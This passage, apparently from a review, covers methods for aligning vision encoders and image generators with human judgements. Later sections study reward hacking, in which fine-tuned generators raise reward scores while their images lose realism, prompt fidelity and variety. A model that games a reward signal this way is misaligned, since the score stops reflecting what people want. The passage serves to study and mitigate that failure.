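For an independent test, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a new dataset, Levels. They recruited 508 people aged 18 to 50 through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 473 after attention checks. They recruited this group separately from the THINGS participants, so any overlap should be small. Each person answered 330 odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs, and five people answered each question. Participants saw only the photographs, so they could not favour any model.

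The questions used three kinds of triplets. Broad triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three images of one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images of one category and one of another. The table gives the percentage of broad triplets on which an encoder's answer matched the majority of the five people. It includes two partial versions of the method, one in which the teacher received no human data and one that fits a matrix to the student without changing its weights.

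| Student encoder | Original | Teacher without human data | Matrix only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet classifier | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L, larger ImageNet classifier | 35.5 | 57.8 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP, trained on image–text pairs | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |

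Across all seven students, accuracy on broad triplets rose from 35–57% to 66–69%. Part of this gain came from copying a stronger encoder, since the teacher without human data produced nearly two-thirds of it for ViT-B. But the same teacher lowered DINOv2's accuracy, and only the version with human data raised it. On average, adding the human judgements increased accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

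The matrix-only column also shows for which models the full procedure is worthwhile. CapPa and SigLIP, which were trained on text as well as images, got almost all of their improvement from the matrix alone. The ImageNet classifiers improved little with the matrix alone, presumably because their output didn't contain the broad categories in a form that a matrix could extract.

The fine-tuned encoders also scored above the 61.9% agreement among people, but the comparison favours the encoders. The human figure is the rate at which one person matched the majority of the other four, while the encoders were scored against the majority of all five. Suppose 60% of people would pick one image and 40% another. A model that always picks the more popular image would match the majority of five people about 68% of the time, but one person would match the majority of four others only about 53% of the time,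 if a coin toss settles ties. PickScore's lead over human guessers has a similar explanation.

Gains on the other triplets were smaller. On fine-grained triplets, the original encoders scored 41% to 63% and the students scored 59% to 63%, below the human figure of 65.9%. The best original encoder didn't improve. The gains in the others are a little surprising, because the THINGS answers mostly concern broad categories. On class-boundary triplets, all seven students reached 93% to 94%, but the best had started at 93.7%.

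People's response times, which were not used in training, provide a further check. Before AligNet, the encoders' uncertainty about a triplet, measured by how evenly they spread their probabilities, was at most weakly correlated with how long people took to answer broad triplets (0.18 or less). After AligNet, the correlations were roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The soft labels were meant to have this effect.

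Muttenthaler and colleagues also gave the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model from 2025. It matched the majority on 61.3% of broad triplets, better than any original encoder but worse than every fine-tuned one.

### Learning from one example and coping with unusual images

An encoder that arranges categories well should make new ones easier to learn. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by freezing each encoder and training a simple classifier on its output with one labelled photograph per category. They used four encoders and ten datasets of subjects such as birds, flowers and scenes. Aligning the encoders with human judgements raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations, and multiplied DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds by 2.7.

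Human judgements explain only a small part of these gains. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the teacher that had no human data, one-shot accuracy also improved, and the version with human data was better by a small but statistically significant margin. Most of the benefit therefore came from the teacher's general quality and from how the procedure picks triplets. Choosing three images at random worked much worse than choosing two from the same cluster.

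The robustness tests used photographs that differ systematically from the training data. In BREEDS, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every encoder on all four BREEDS tests. Some students outperformed the teacher on one of them, which Muttenthaler and colleagues take as a hint that the human data matters more here.

On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5 in the main experiments. Across six variations of ImageNet, it rose by 2.6 points on average. Results were mixed for blurred or noisy images and for sketches and sculptures, where the SigLIP encoders became slightly worse. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on these variations.

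*When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, where the lead researcher works, overstates these results. It reports "no loss in performance" and consistent improvements, which is hard to reconcile with eight one-shot cases that didn't improve and the SigLIP encoders' losses.

### What unanimous agreement with AligNet means

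The paper reports that every participant in one study agreed more with the AligNet encoder than with a comparison encoder. Both were versions of ViT-B, and the comparison encoder had learned from the teacher without human data, so this result does not compare AligNet with the original ViT-B.

Muttenthaler and colleagues searched each ImageNet category for pairs of images on which the two encoders disagreed most. They kept 200 pairs. AligNet treated half of them as much more similar than the comparison encoder did, and the other half as much less similar. The researchers asked 49 people, recruited through Prolific, to ignore superficial visual features and rate how similar in meaning the two images in a pair were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants did not choose between models.

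All 49 raters gave a higher average rating to the pairs that AligNet treated as similar. If the encoders had been equally good, this would be about as likely as a fair coin landing heads 49 times in a row. AligNet's similarities also correlated with people's ratings at 0.64, while the comparison encoder's correlation was −0.12, which is not clearly different from zero.

"Every participant" therefore refers to averages over 200 extreme pairs. Individual participants may have disagreed with AligNet on some of those pairs, and they might not notice a difference on ordinary ones. The instructions also favoured AligNet somewhat, since they told people to judge by content, and the comparison encoder seems to separate images by features such as colour and style. That encoder was also a weak baseline, because training without human data had pushed images of the same category further apart than they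 were in the original ViT-B, whereas people's ratings implied that they should be closer together. The result is strong evidence that the human data changed what AligNet learned from the teacher, but it doesn't show how much closer AligNet is to human judgements than the encoder it started from.

### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives each pair of images a fixed similarity, but people's judgements depend on what else they are looking at. A horse pulling a cart belongs with a canoe if the context is transport and with a dog if the context is animals. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that uses an additional image to set the context.

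First, the program transforms each image's numbers with a learned matrix and scales them to a standard length, giving $\tilde x$. A small network then turns the context image $c$ into a matrix $B_c$, and the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$s_{ij\mid c} = (B_c\,\tilde x_i)\cdot(B_c\,\tilde x_j)$$

Different contexts give different matrices, and each matrix strengthens some features and weakens others. In one of the paper's examples, the model picks the odd one out from images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, it picks the dog. With a picture of a deer as context, it picks the canoe, as people did.

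The human data came from an existing experiment in which people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the centre image. Born and colleagues combined the two chosen images with each of the six rejected ones, giving six triplets per answer. In each triplet, the rejected image was the odd one out and the centre image was the context.

In tests of three encoders, each in its original form and after AligNet training, the context-sensitive version matched people's choices best in all six cases, by up to 15% over a version without context. After AligNet training, the three encoders performed almost equally well with context, so the two kinds of training seem to complement each other.

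Part of the gain is expected, because people chose the images for their similarity to the centre image, which the version without context never received. A stricter test would compare the model with a baseline that discards whichever of the three images is least like the centre one. The test answers were also held out from the same dataset, so some people may have supplied both training and test choices.

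### Training on the regions people use

Similarity judgements don't show which parts of a picture people rely on. To find out, researchers at Brown University built ClickMe, an online game in which a person marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object as early as it can. The game produced maps of the important parts for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Clicktionary, a smaller version in which a second person does the guessing, covered 200 other photographs and gave more reliable maps.

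Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these human maps with maps from 84 networks. They made each network's map by calculating how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. They then divided the correlation between the human and network maps by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the human players.

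People mostly marked parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings. DenseNet121 agreed with people most, at 38% of the human level. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached only 22% of the human level, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

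These percentages need careful interpretation because photographers usually put the subject in the middle. The average of all the human maps, used for every image, therefore already matches people moderately well, and only half of the 84 networks beat it. Sensitivity to single pixels is also only one way to work out what a network relies on, and another could rank the networks differently. However, Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off on Clicktionary and in an experiment with 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible.

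To bring the maps closer together, Fel and colleagues added a term to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_i \big\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+\big\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the network's map and $\phi$ is the map people made. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so that the two maps can match in the general area even if they differ in detail. $z$ rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average regions. A small term, left out here, keeps the weights from growing too large.

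Four networks trained this way, including a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, were more accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks, and the parts of an image they relied on were closer to those people use. The gains were similar on the Clicktionary images, which had supplied no training maps. No person compared the networks' answers, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the retrained classifiers.

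### Whether accuracy and human likeness must diverge

Fel and colleagues' networks all date from 2022 or earlier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the comparison with the same data, so it adds no independent evidence that newer networks behave the same way.

In the AligNet results, the largest ImageNet classifier, ViT-L, before fine-tuning agreed with people more often than the other six encoders on class-boundary triplets (93.7%) and less often than any of them on broad ones (35.5%). A network can therefore be excellent at telling categories apart but arrange them in a way that people find strange. Agreement on the broad triplets fell slightly with size, from 40% for the small classifier to 36% for the medium and 35% for the large.

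AligNet reversed that order, to 67%, 68% and 69%. The larger networks could therefore learn a more human-like arrangement, but their original training had not favoured it. Born and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest this, because the encoder trained on ImageNet labels seemed to gain the most from both AligNet and context.

This suggests that accuracy and human likeness diverge when the training loss measures only accuracy, and that training on both can improve both. It is weaker evidence that human likeness itself makes a classifier more accurate, because in the one experiment that separated the two, the teacher without human data produced most of the one-shot gains.

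### Teaching CLIP to ignore misleading text

The methods described so far learn from similarity or from marked regions. Preference optimisation, which trains on a better and a worse answer to the same input, can also be applied to a classifier such as CLIP, which may label a photograph of a dog "cat" if someone writes "cat" across it.

Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, created preference data by using a program to add misleading words to photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. For each photograph, the correct label was the preferred answer and the added word was the rejected one. No human rater took part, so "preferred" here means "correct" according to the ImageNet label.

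CLIP suits direct preference optimization better than a diffusion model does. It picks from a fixed list of labels, so a program can compute each label's probability exactly instead of estimating it from denoising errors. If the text encoder stays frozen, the quantity that training increases takes a simple form:

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\big(I_\theta(x) - I_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\cdot\big(T(y_w) - T(y_l)\big)$$

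The retrained and original image encoders represent photograph $x$ as the vectors $I_\theta(x)$ and $I_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The text encoder represents the correct and the written label as the vectors $T(y_w)$ and $T(y_l)$, and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. Training thus moves the photograph's vector in the direction from "cat" to "dog".

The loss lowers the probability of the rejected label faster than it raises the probability of the preferred label, so Afzali and colleagues added a penalty for changing CLIP's outputs on clean photographs.

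Of the three preference losses tested, KTO, which Diffusion-KTO adapts to images, worked best. On eight datasets with misleading text added, average accuracy rose from 31.3% to 51.7%, compared with 46.3% for the best earlier defence. Without one dataset of satellite images, the average lead over that defence falls from 5.4 points to 3.4. On unaltered images, the retrained model was on average 0.8 points less accurate than the best of the methods it was compared with.

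### Adjusting how much gender counts

Afzali and colleagues applied the same approach to gender, using photographs of men and women doing various activities and jobs. For a photograph of a man working, they made "The woman is working" the preferred caption and "The man is working" the rejected one. A second term in the training objective, which used captions about "the person", preserved the model's ability to recognize the activity.

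Nobody wants a model that systematically confuses men and women. The purpose was to find out which directions in CLIP's numbers represent gender, so that a developer can turn them up or down. Training changed only one matrix $W$, applied to the output of both encoders. Any matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where $V$ picks out a set of directions, the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches or shrinks each one, and $U$ rotates the result. The developer then replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma^t$:

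- At $t=0$, every stretching factor is 1, and CLIP's similarities are the original ones.
- At $t=1$, the model has its reversed understanding of gender.
- At some point in between, it predicts "man" and "woman" about equally often.

Accuracy on the activities stayed stable throughout, and changing $t$ requires no retraining. The same method can control how much CLIP relies on written words or on objects.

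In an image search for "an image of a police", the original CLIP returned eight men and two women, while the neutral setting returned five of each. This is a single query, so it doesn't show how well the method works across occupations. The researchers chose equal numbers as the target without asking people who use image search whether they want that. The result shows only that a developer can reach the target.

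### Image search that favours attractive pictures

Aesthetic image search comes closest to the preference training of image generators, because what people like matters in both. An encoder trained like CLIP ignores beauty, so it may rank an ugly match above a beautiful one. Commercial search engines usually correct this with extra models that filter or reorder the results. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval*, trained the encoder itself to favour beautiful matches, so that retrieval takes a single step.

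Their training preferences came entirely from other models:

1. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 80,000 queries that imitated those of real users, then expanded each with visual details. "An IG style pic of sofa" became a description of a sleek modern sofa with clean lines and neutral colours.
2. The existing encoder retrieved 400 images for each expanded query, and semantic and aesthetic models scored them.
3. The program took 25 of these at regular intervals and arranged them in a five-by-five grid. Moving down the grid, images matched the expanded query less well. Within each row, the program sorted them by score.
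4. Every pair in the same row or column became a preference pair, which gives 100 pairs per query and eight million in total.

The encoder was then trained on the original short queries with a version of direct preference optimization, combined with its original training objective. The aim was for it to retrieve the images that a longer query and an aesthetic filter would have ranked highly. Human preferences influenced this training only indirectly, through whatever the scoring models had learned from them.

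Zhang and colleagues used human raters at the testing stage. Their benchmark, HPIR, has 150 queries, each with two groups of five images. For each query, the majority of 30 people decided which group was more accurate and which was more attractive. A query's weight is $2N/30 - 1$, where $N$ is the number of people in the majority, so the weight is 1 for a unanimous verdict and 0 for a 15–15 split. The table gives the weighted percentage of queries on which each encoder favoured the same group as the majority.

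| Encoder | Attractiveness, before | Attractiveness, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| DataComp, a similar open encoder | 62.7 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 74.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 59.4 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 71.7 |

Scores on standard search benchmarks barely changed, so the encoders became better at predicting taste without losing much of their ability to match words and pictures. Five human experts scored about 83% on attractiveness, which leaves room for improvement. The test isn't fully independent because Zhang and colleagues also used HPIR to choose the aesthetic model that sorted the training images, which may have inflated the results.

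Much of the benefit is available without fine-tuning. Expanding the query with a language model raised the original encoder's attractiveness score from 59.4 to 72.4, more than fine-tuning did. Even repeating the same query several times raised it to 65.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that good photographs on the web tend to have longer captions, so a longer query retrieves better pictures whatever words it contains. Fine-tuning does avoid the need to call a language model for every search.

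Human labellers also compared whole lists of search results for 150 queries. On attractiveness, the fine-tuned encoder beat the original on 55 queries, lost on 38 and tied on 57. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the "win and similar" rate of 74.7%, which counts every tie in the new encoder's favour. Excluding ties, it won 59% of the comparisons, which could still be chance. If the two encoders were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. Against Getty's image search, which draws on a different collection, the fine-tuned encoder won on 38 queries and lost on 58, but its "win and similar" rate was 61.3%. In describing these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labellers took part or whether the labellers knew which system had produced each list.

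For most other system comparisons, the paper used GPT-4V, a multimodal model from 2023, as a judge. When GPT-4V was shown each HPIR pair in only one order, it matched the human majority on attractiveness 64.5% of the time, because it tended to favour whichever group came first. Zhang and colleagues then ran each comparison in both orders and counted only consistent verdicts, which raised the match to 86.7%. This is as high as the human experts' figure, but it excludes the pairs on which GPT-4V's verdicts differed, which are probably those where the two groups were hardest to tell apart.

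## When the reward score rises and image quality falls

Fine-tuning a generator against a reward model can make its images worse while the score keeps rising, as Shen and colleagues found when they fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with ReFL.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces the problem to the limited set of examples a reward model learns from. On images like those examples, a high score usually means a good image, so early training improves quality. But further training for a higher score eventually moves the generator towards images unlike any that people rated, where the reward model is least reliable. Superficial features that often accompanied good images in the examples, such as high contrast, can then dominate the score.

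Suppose people would rate images from 0 to 10, and the reward model is off by at most 1 on familiar images. Then no familiar image can score above 11. If the model can be off by 10 on unfamiliar images, one that people would rate 3 can score 13, and training will favour it over the best familiar image. Unfamiliar images that score too low don't balance this out, because training moves away from them.

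### How different rewards fail

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the failures that different rewards cause. They used Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model that generates an image as a sequence of small pieces instead of removing noise, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

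- HPS v2, which predicts people's preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS v2 and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. Using HPS v2 as the reward raised preference and aesthetic scores, but the images became less closely matched to their prompts. They also became vivid and oversaturated, a fault that Lee and colleagues had seen in some of their images in 2023. Soon after step 1,200, the scores began to collapse.

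Grounding DINO and ORM had roughly the opposite effect. The generator showed the requested objects more reliably, but its scenes were simple, with less variety and realism, and its aesthetic scores fell.

All four rewards also led to images with broken structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one that people had labelled as free of such artefacts and one that contained them. They then measured how accurately each reward model scored the artefact-free image higher, counting a tie as half right.

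| Reward model | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS v2 did about as well as guessing, and the aesthetic score favoured the flawed image more than half the time. This helps explain why combining rewards only partly solved the problem. Grounding DINO can correct HPS v2's errors when an object is missing, but it gave both images the same score in 71% of these pairs, so it could rarely correct them when an object was deformed.

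### What ArtifactReward changed

ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' remedy, asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The model's weights stay fixed. A program repeatedly rewrites the question, using examples the model got wrong, and keeps the versions that best separate clean images from flawed ones. This took only about 200 labelled examples, but Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so the 80% accuracy may be too high.

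They then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards during training. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the larger generator on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS v2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
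| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPS v2 + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but lost much of the aesthetic gain from HPS v2. Some of that gain may have come from the exaggerated colours, so losing it isn't necessarily bad.

No people rated the trained generators' images, so these results don't show whether anyone prefers them. ArtifactReward makes prediction errors, and longer training could exploit those too.

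Training the smaller, weaker generator on HPS v2 alone raised all three of its WISE scores, including realism, which rose from 0.355 to 0.452. The same reward had made the stronger generator's images less realistic and less faithful to their prompts.

### Penalising detail the prompt did not mention

At the ICCV conference in 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, proposed an explanation for this kind of reversal. Scores built on text–image matching treat the prompt as a full description of the picture, so they can penalise anything the prompt leaves out. Ba and colleagues approximate the CLIP score as

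$$\text{CLIP score} \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v)$ the information in the image, and $I(v;t)$ the information they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units. A weak generator's image contains 4 units but shares only 2 with the prompt, so it scores 0.5. A plain, faithful image shares all 4 and contains 5 in total, which gives 0.89. If a better generator adds texture, atmosphere and a detailed background, the total might rise to 16, and the score falls back to 0.5.

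CLIP doesn't measure information in this way, so the formula is only an analogy. Ba and colleagues tested the idea by generating images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from short prompts and from more detailed versions written by a language model. The more detailed images had a lower average CLIP score (0.326 versus 0.340). But PickScore fell only from 22.03 to 22.01, which corresponds to a 50.5% chance of preferring the plainer image, and the HPS v2 score barely changed. The bias is clear in CLIP but almost absent from the two models trained on human preferences.

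The fine-tuning results show a similar split. Training the generator on the CLIP score cut its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.13. Training on PickScore lowered it to 0.66, while HPS v2 left it at 0.69 and ImageReward raised it to 0.70. These results weakly support Ba and colleagues' claim that existing preference models degrade strong generators.

The broader pattern also appears in Xue and colleagues' GenEval results, where training with HPS v2.1 as the reward model helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 but hurt the stronger FLUX.1-dev. One possible cause of the decline is that these reward models penalise detail, but their training on older images may matter more.

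Ba and colleagues' alternative uses two scores. The ICT score stops rising once an image contains everything in the prompt, so extra detail doesn't lower it. The HP score depends only on the image. For training, they added 360,000 images, made from detailed prompts, to existing Pick-a-Pic pairs and assumed that each new image was better than both images in the original pair.

The combined score was right on 88.8% of test pairs, compared with 79.0% for PickScore, but its whole advantage came from pairs whose labels Ba and colleagues had assumed. On the pairs that people had judged, it was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

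The human test is better evidence. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts from PartiPrompts, in random order, and judged how well they expressed the prompt and how appealing they looked. The generator trained on the HP score won 70.9% of comparisons with the base model and 61.7% of those with a version trained on PickScore. The annotators were probably outside evaluators, since the human training labels came from Pick-a-Pic's users. The study doesn't report the number of votes per pair or whether the annotators knew which model made each image. The annotators didn't compare the PickScore version with the base model, so the test can't show whether training on PickScore made the generator worse.

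### Why images for one prompt become alike

A generator can also lose variety when every image it makes is attractive. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that maximising the average reward alone leads to this result. If a generator makes image $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its average reward is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \le \max_x r(x)$$

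and the two sides are equal only when the generator makes nothing but top-scoring images. If one image scores highest, the ideal generator makes that image every time.

Jena and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their proof holds even for a reward that measures human taste perfectly. A better reward model therefore can't solve the problem by itself. The training objective has to favor variety, or something has to constrain the generator. Clark and colleagues had tried randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training. Jena and colleagues show that this replaces the original reward with the average over all the partly disabled versions, which has the same problem.

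Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, mixes the base and fine-tuned models' predictions at each denoising step:

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + \left(1-\gamma(t)\right)f_{\text{tuned}}(x_t,t)$$

The weight $\gamma(t)$ falls from 1 at the noisiest step to 0 at the last. The base model therefore sets the composition, which provides variety, and the fine-tuned model adds the style and detail. ImageReFL also uses the base model for the early steps and the fine-tuned model for the later ones. But the early steps also determine how many objects appear and where, so the method can do little to correct a wrong count.

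In the human test, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes on 40 complex prompts from PartiPrompts. They saw nine images from each method side by side, in shuffled order. They preferred the mixed model to ordinary DRaFT for both diversity and quality, and didn't find it less faithful to the prompt. Jena and colleagues give the rates only in charts. The participants almost certainly hadn't supplied the training ratings, which came from Pick-a-Pic's users and Wu and colleagues' contractors. But DRaFT without any safeguard is a weak baseline, and the participants didn't compare the mixed model with the base model.

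Another option is to reward variety directly. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) groups a prompt's images by similarity and gives extra reward according to group size to encourage the generator to explore unusual results. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) warns that a generator can exploit a combined reward for quality and variety. If one unit of variety is worth two points of quality, replacing a good image with an odd one increases the combined reward whenever it adds a unit of variety and lowers quality by less than two points.

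Variety can also disappear across prompts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, show an oily, heavily rendered image that HPS v2.1 scored highly and a person did not, although the prompt asked for minimalism. Their benchmark tests whether a generator can still produce particular identities, styles, layouts or tones on request, using 3,200 prompts that name them. If it can't, rewording the prompt won't restore the missing variety.

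### Closeness penalties and early stopping

Penalising distance from the base model limits both kinds of damage, but the right strength is hard to find. When Jena and colleagues trained with DRaFT on PickScore and added this penalty, SDXL made high-quality images at a strength of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that setting and worked best at 0.1. Testing each setting took 32 GPU-hours. The penalty also applies to every denoising step, so it restricts improvements in fine detail as well as changes that reduce variety.

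A mild penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) used Flow-GRPO with a penalty strength of 0.01 to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3. The generator's score on UniGenBench++, an automatic test of how well images follow prompts, fell from 61.0 to 58.8. For a prompt about a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

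There is no evidence from human raters that the penalty itself helps. Neither the participants in Jena and colleagues' study nor the raters in Fan and colleagues' test of DPOK compared models trained with and without it.

Early stopping is simpler, but the reward score may still be rising when image quality starts to fall, so developers need human ratings or an independent measure to decide when to stop. Even stopping in time may not improve the model. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on selected images, stopping after the first round would have avoided the later decline, but the model would have been no better than the one they started with.

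### Using several rewards at once

Measuring several rewards can reveal where one of them fails. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3%, but HPS v2 had fallen 2.8% and the HP score 4.4%.

The usual response is to add the rewards together with fixed weights. Ba and colleagues argue that this still causes reward hacking because it sets one target for all prompts, although the highest achievable reward differs between them. But the target is a constant in their loss, so it has no effect on the gradient. Reward hacking more likely happens because the loss keeps pushing the reward up after an image is as good as it can realistically be.

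One method sets a separate target for each prompt. The base model makes 50 images, and the program keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every reward. Training then moves the rewards of new images towards those of the kept ones. GPT-4o checks for signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In a separate test on 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time.

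The gain is modest by the strictest automatic measure. Only 17.1% of images beat the base model's on all four rewards, compared with 13.7% for the best alternative and the 6.3% expected if each reward were an independent coin toss.

People saw a larger difference. Ten annotators compared images in random order for prompts from DiffusionDB, judging faithfulness and visual appeal.

| New method compared with | Win rate of new method |
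|---|---|
| Base model (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo) | 76.3% |
| Training on the HP score alone | 61.3% |
| Training on HPS v2 alone | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum of four rewards | 79.6% |

The weighted-sum model did no better against the new method than the base model did. This suggests that simply adding rewards together did little to make people prefer the model's images, although the annotators never compared the weighted-sum and base models directly.

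Ba and colleagues say they used 300 prompts, but all their published win rates match whole numbers of wins out of 93, such as 71 of 93 for the first. Each rate is therefore probably based on 93 judgments, which would give the 61.3% win rate a margin of error of about 10 points. The annotators were probably outside evaluators, but Ba and colleagues don't say whether these evaluators knew which model made each image.

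### Written criteria instead of a single score

AutoRubric-T2I, Kao and colleagues' method, replaces the single score with rules that people can read. It learns them from 256 preference pairs, taken from either HPDv3 or Pick-a-Pic:

1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules.
2. Qwen3-VL-8B estimates the probability $s_j$ that an image satisfies rule $j$.
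3. A regression gives each rule a weight $w_j$, so that an image's total score is $S=\sum_j w_j s_j$. The program keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights.
4. Gemini writes new rules for pairs that the current ones rank wrongly, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

The regression minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln\left(1+e^{-(S_w-S_l)}\right) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected images. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second charges for every unit of weight, which drives the weights of redundant rules to zero.

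The small number of pairs is slightly misleading because an existing reward model helped select them. Scoring with the rules also takes a lot of compute, because the vision-language model has to run 20 times per image.

On 1,000 pairs judged by experts, the rules learned from HPDv3 agreed with the experts 62.5% of the time and HPSv3 did 59.4% of the time. On HPDv3's own test pairs, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the rules 63.9%. The rules were more useful for training. The table shows automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on short prompts from UniGenBench++ and TIIF, another test of how well images follow instructions.

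| Training reward | TIIF | UniGenBench++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
| Rules learned from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 62.7 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 61.0 |
| Rules learned from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 62.4 |

Written rules can still contain the biases of the ratings they came from. In one set learned from HPDv3, the rule with the highest weight (1.52) favors realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, puts atmosphere ahead of details such as the number of objects if the image looks much better overall. A rule against leaving out requested objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of only 0.02. A developer can read and change these rules, unlike a bias hidden in HPSv3's weights.

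In the human test, 30 graduate students each judged 20 prompts, picking the best of four unlabelled images shown in random order. The images came from the base model and from versions trained on a single-score reward model, on rules from an earlier method, and on AutoRubric-T2I. Kao and colleagues report that the students chose AutoRubric-T2I's image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The students almost certainly did not supply the training preferences, which came from existing datasets.

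The instructions probably helped AutoRubric-T2I by encouraging the students to check objects, positions and other details of the prompt. The reported margin of error of about 4 points treats all 600 choices as independent, but they came from 30 people judging the same 20 prompts, so the result could change by more than 4 points on a new set of prompts.

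## Blind votes by the public on preference-trained generators

Developers who test a fine-tuned generator on people usually pick the prompts and recruit the judges themselves. On a public image arena, visitors supply their own prompts and vote without knowing which models they are comparing. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues, all affiliated with Arena, reported how two preference-trained generators did in such a vote.

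### How the voting works

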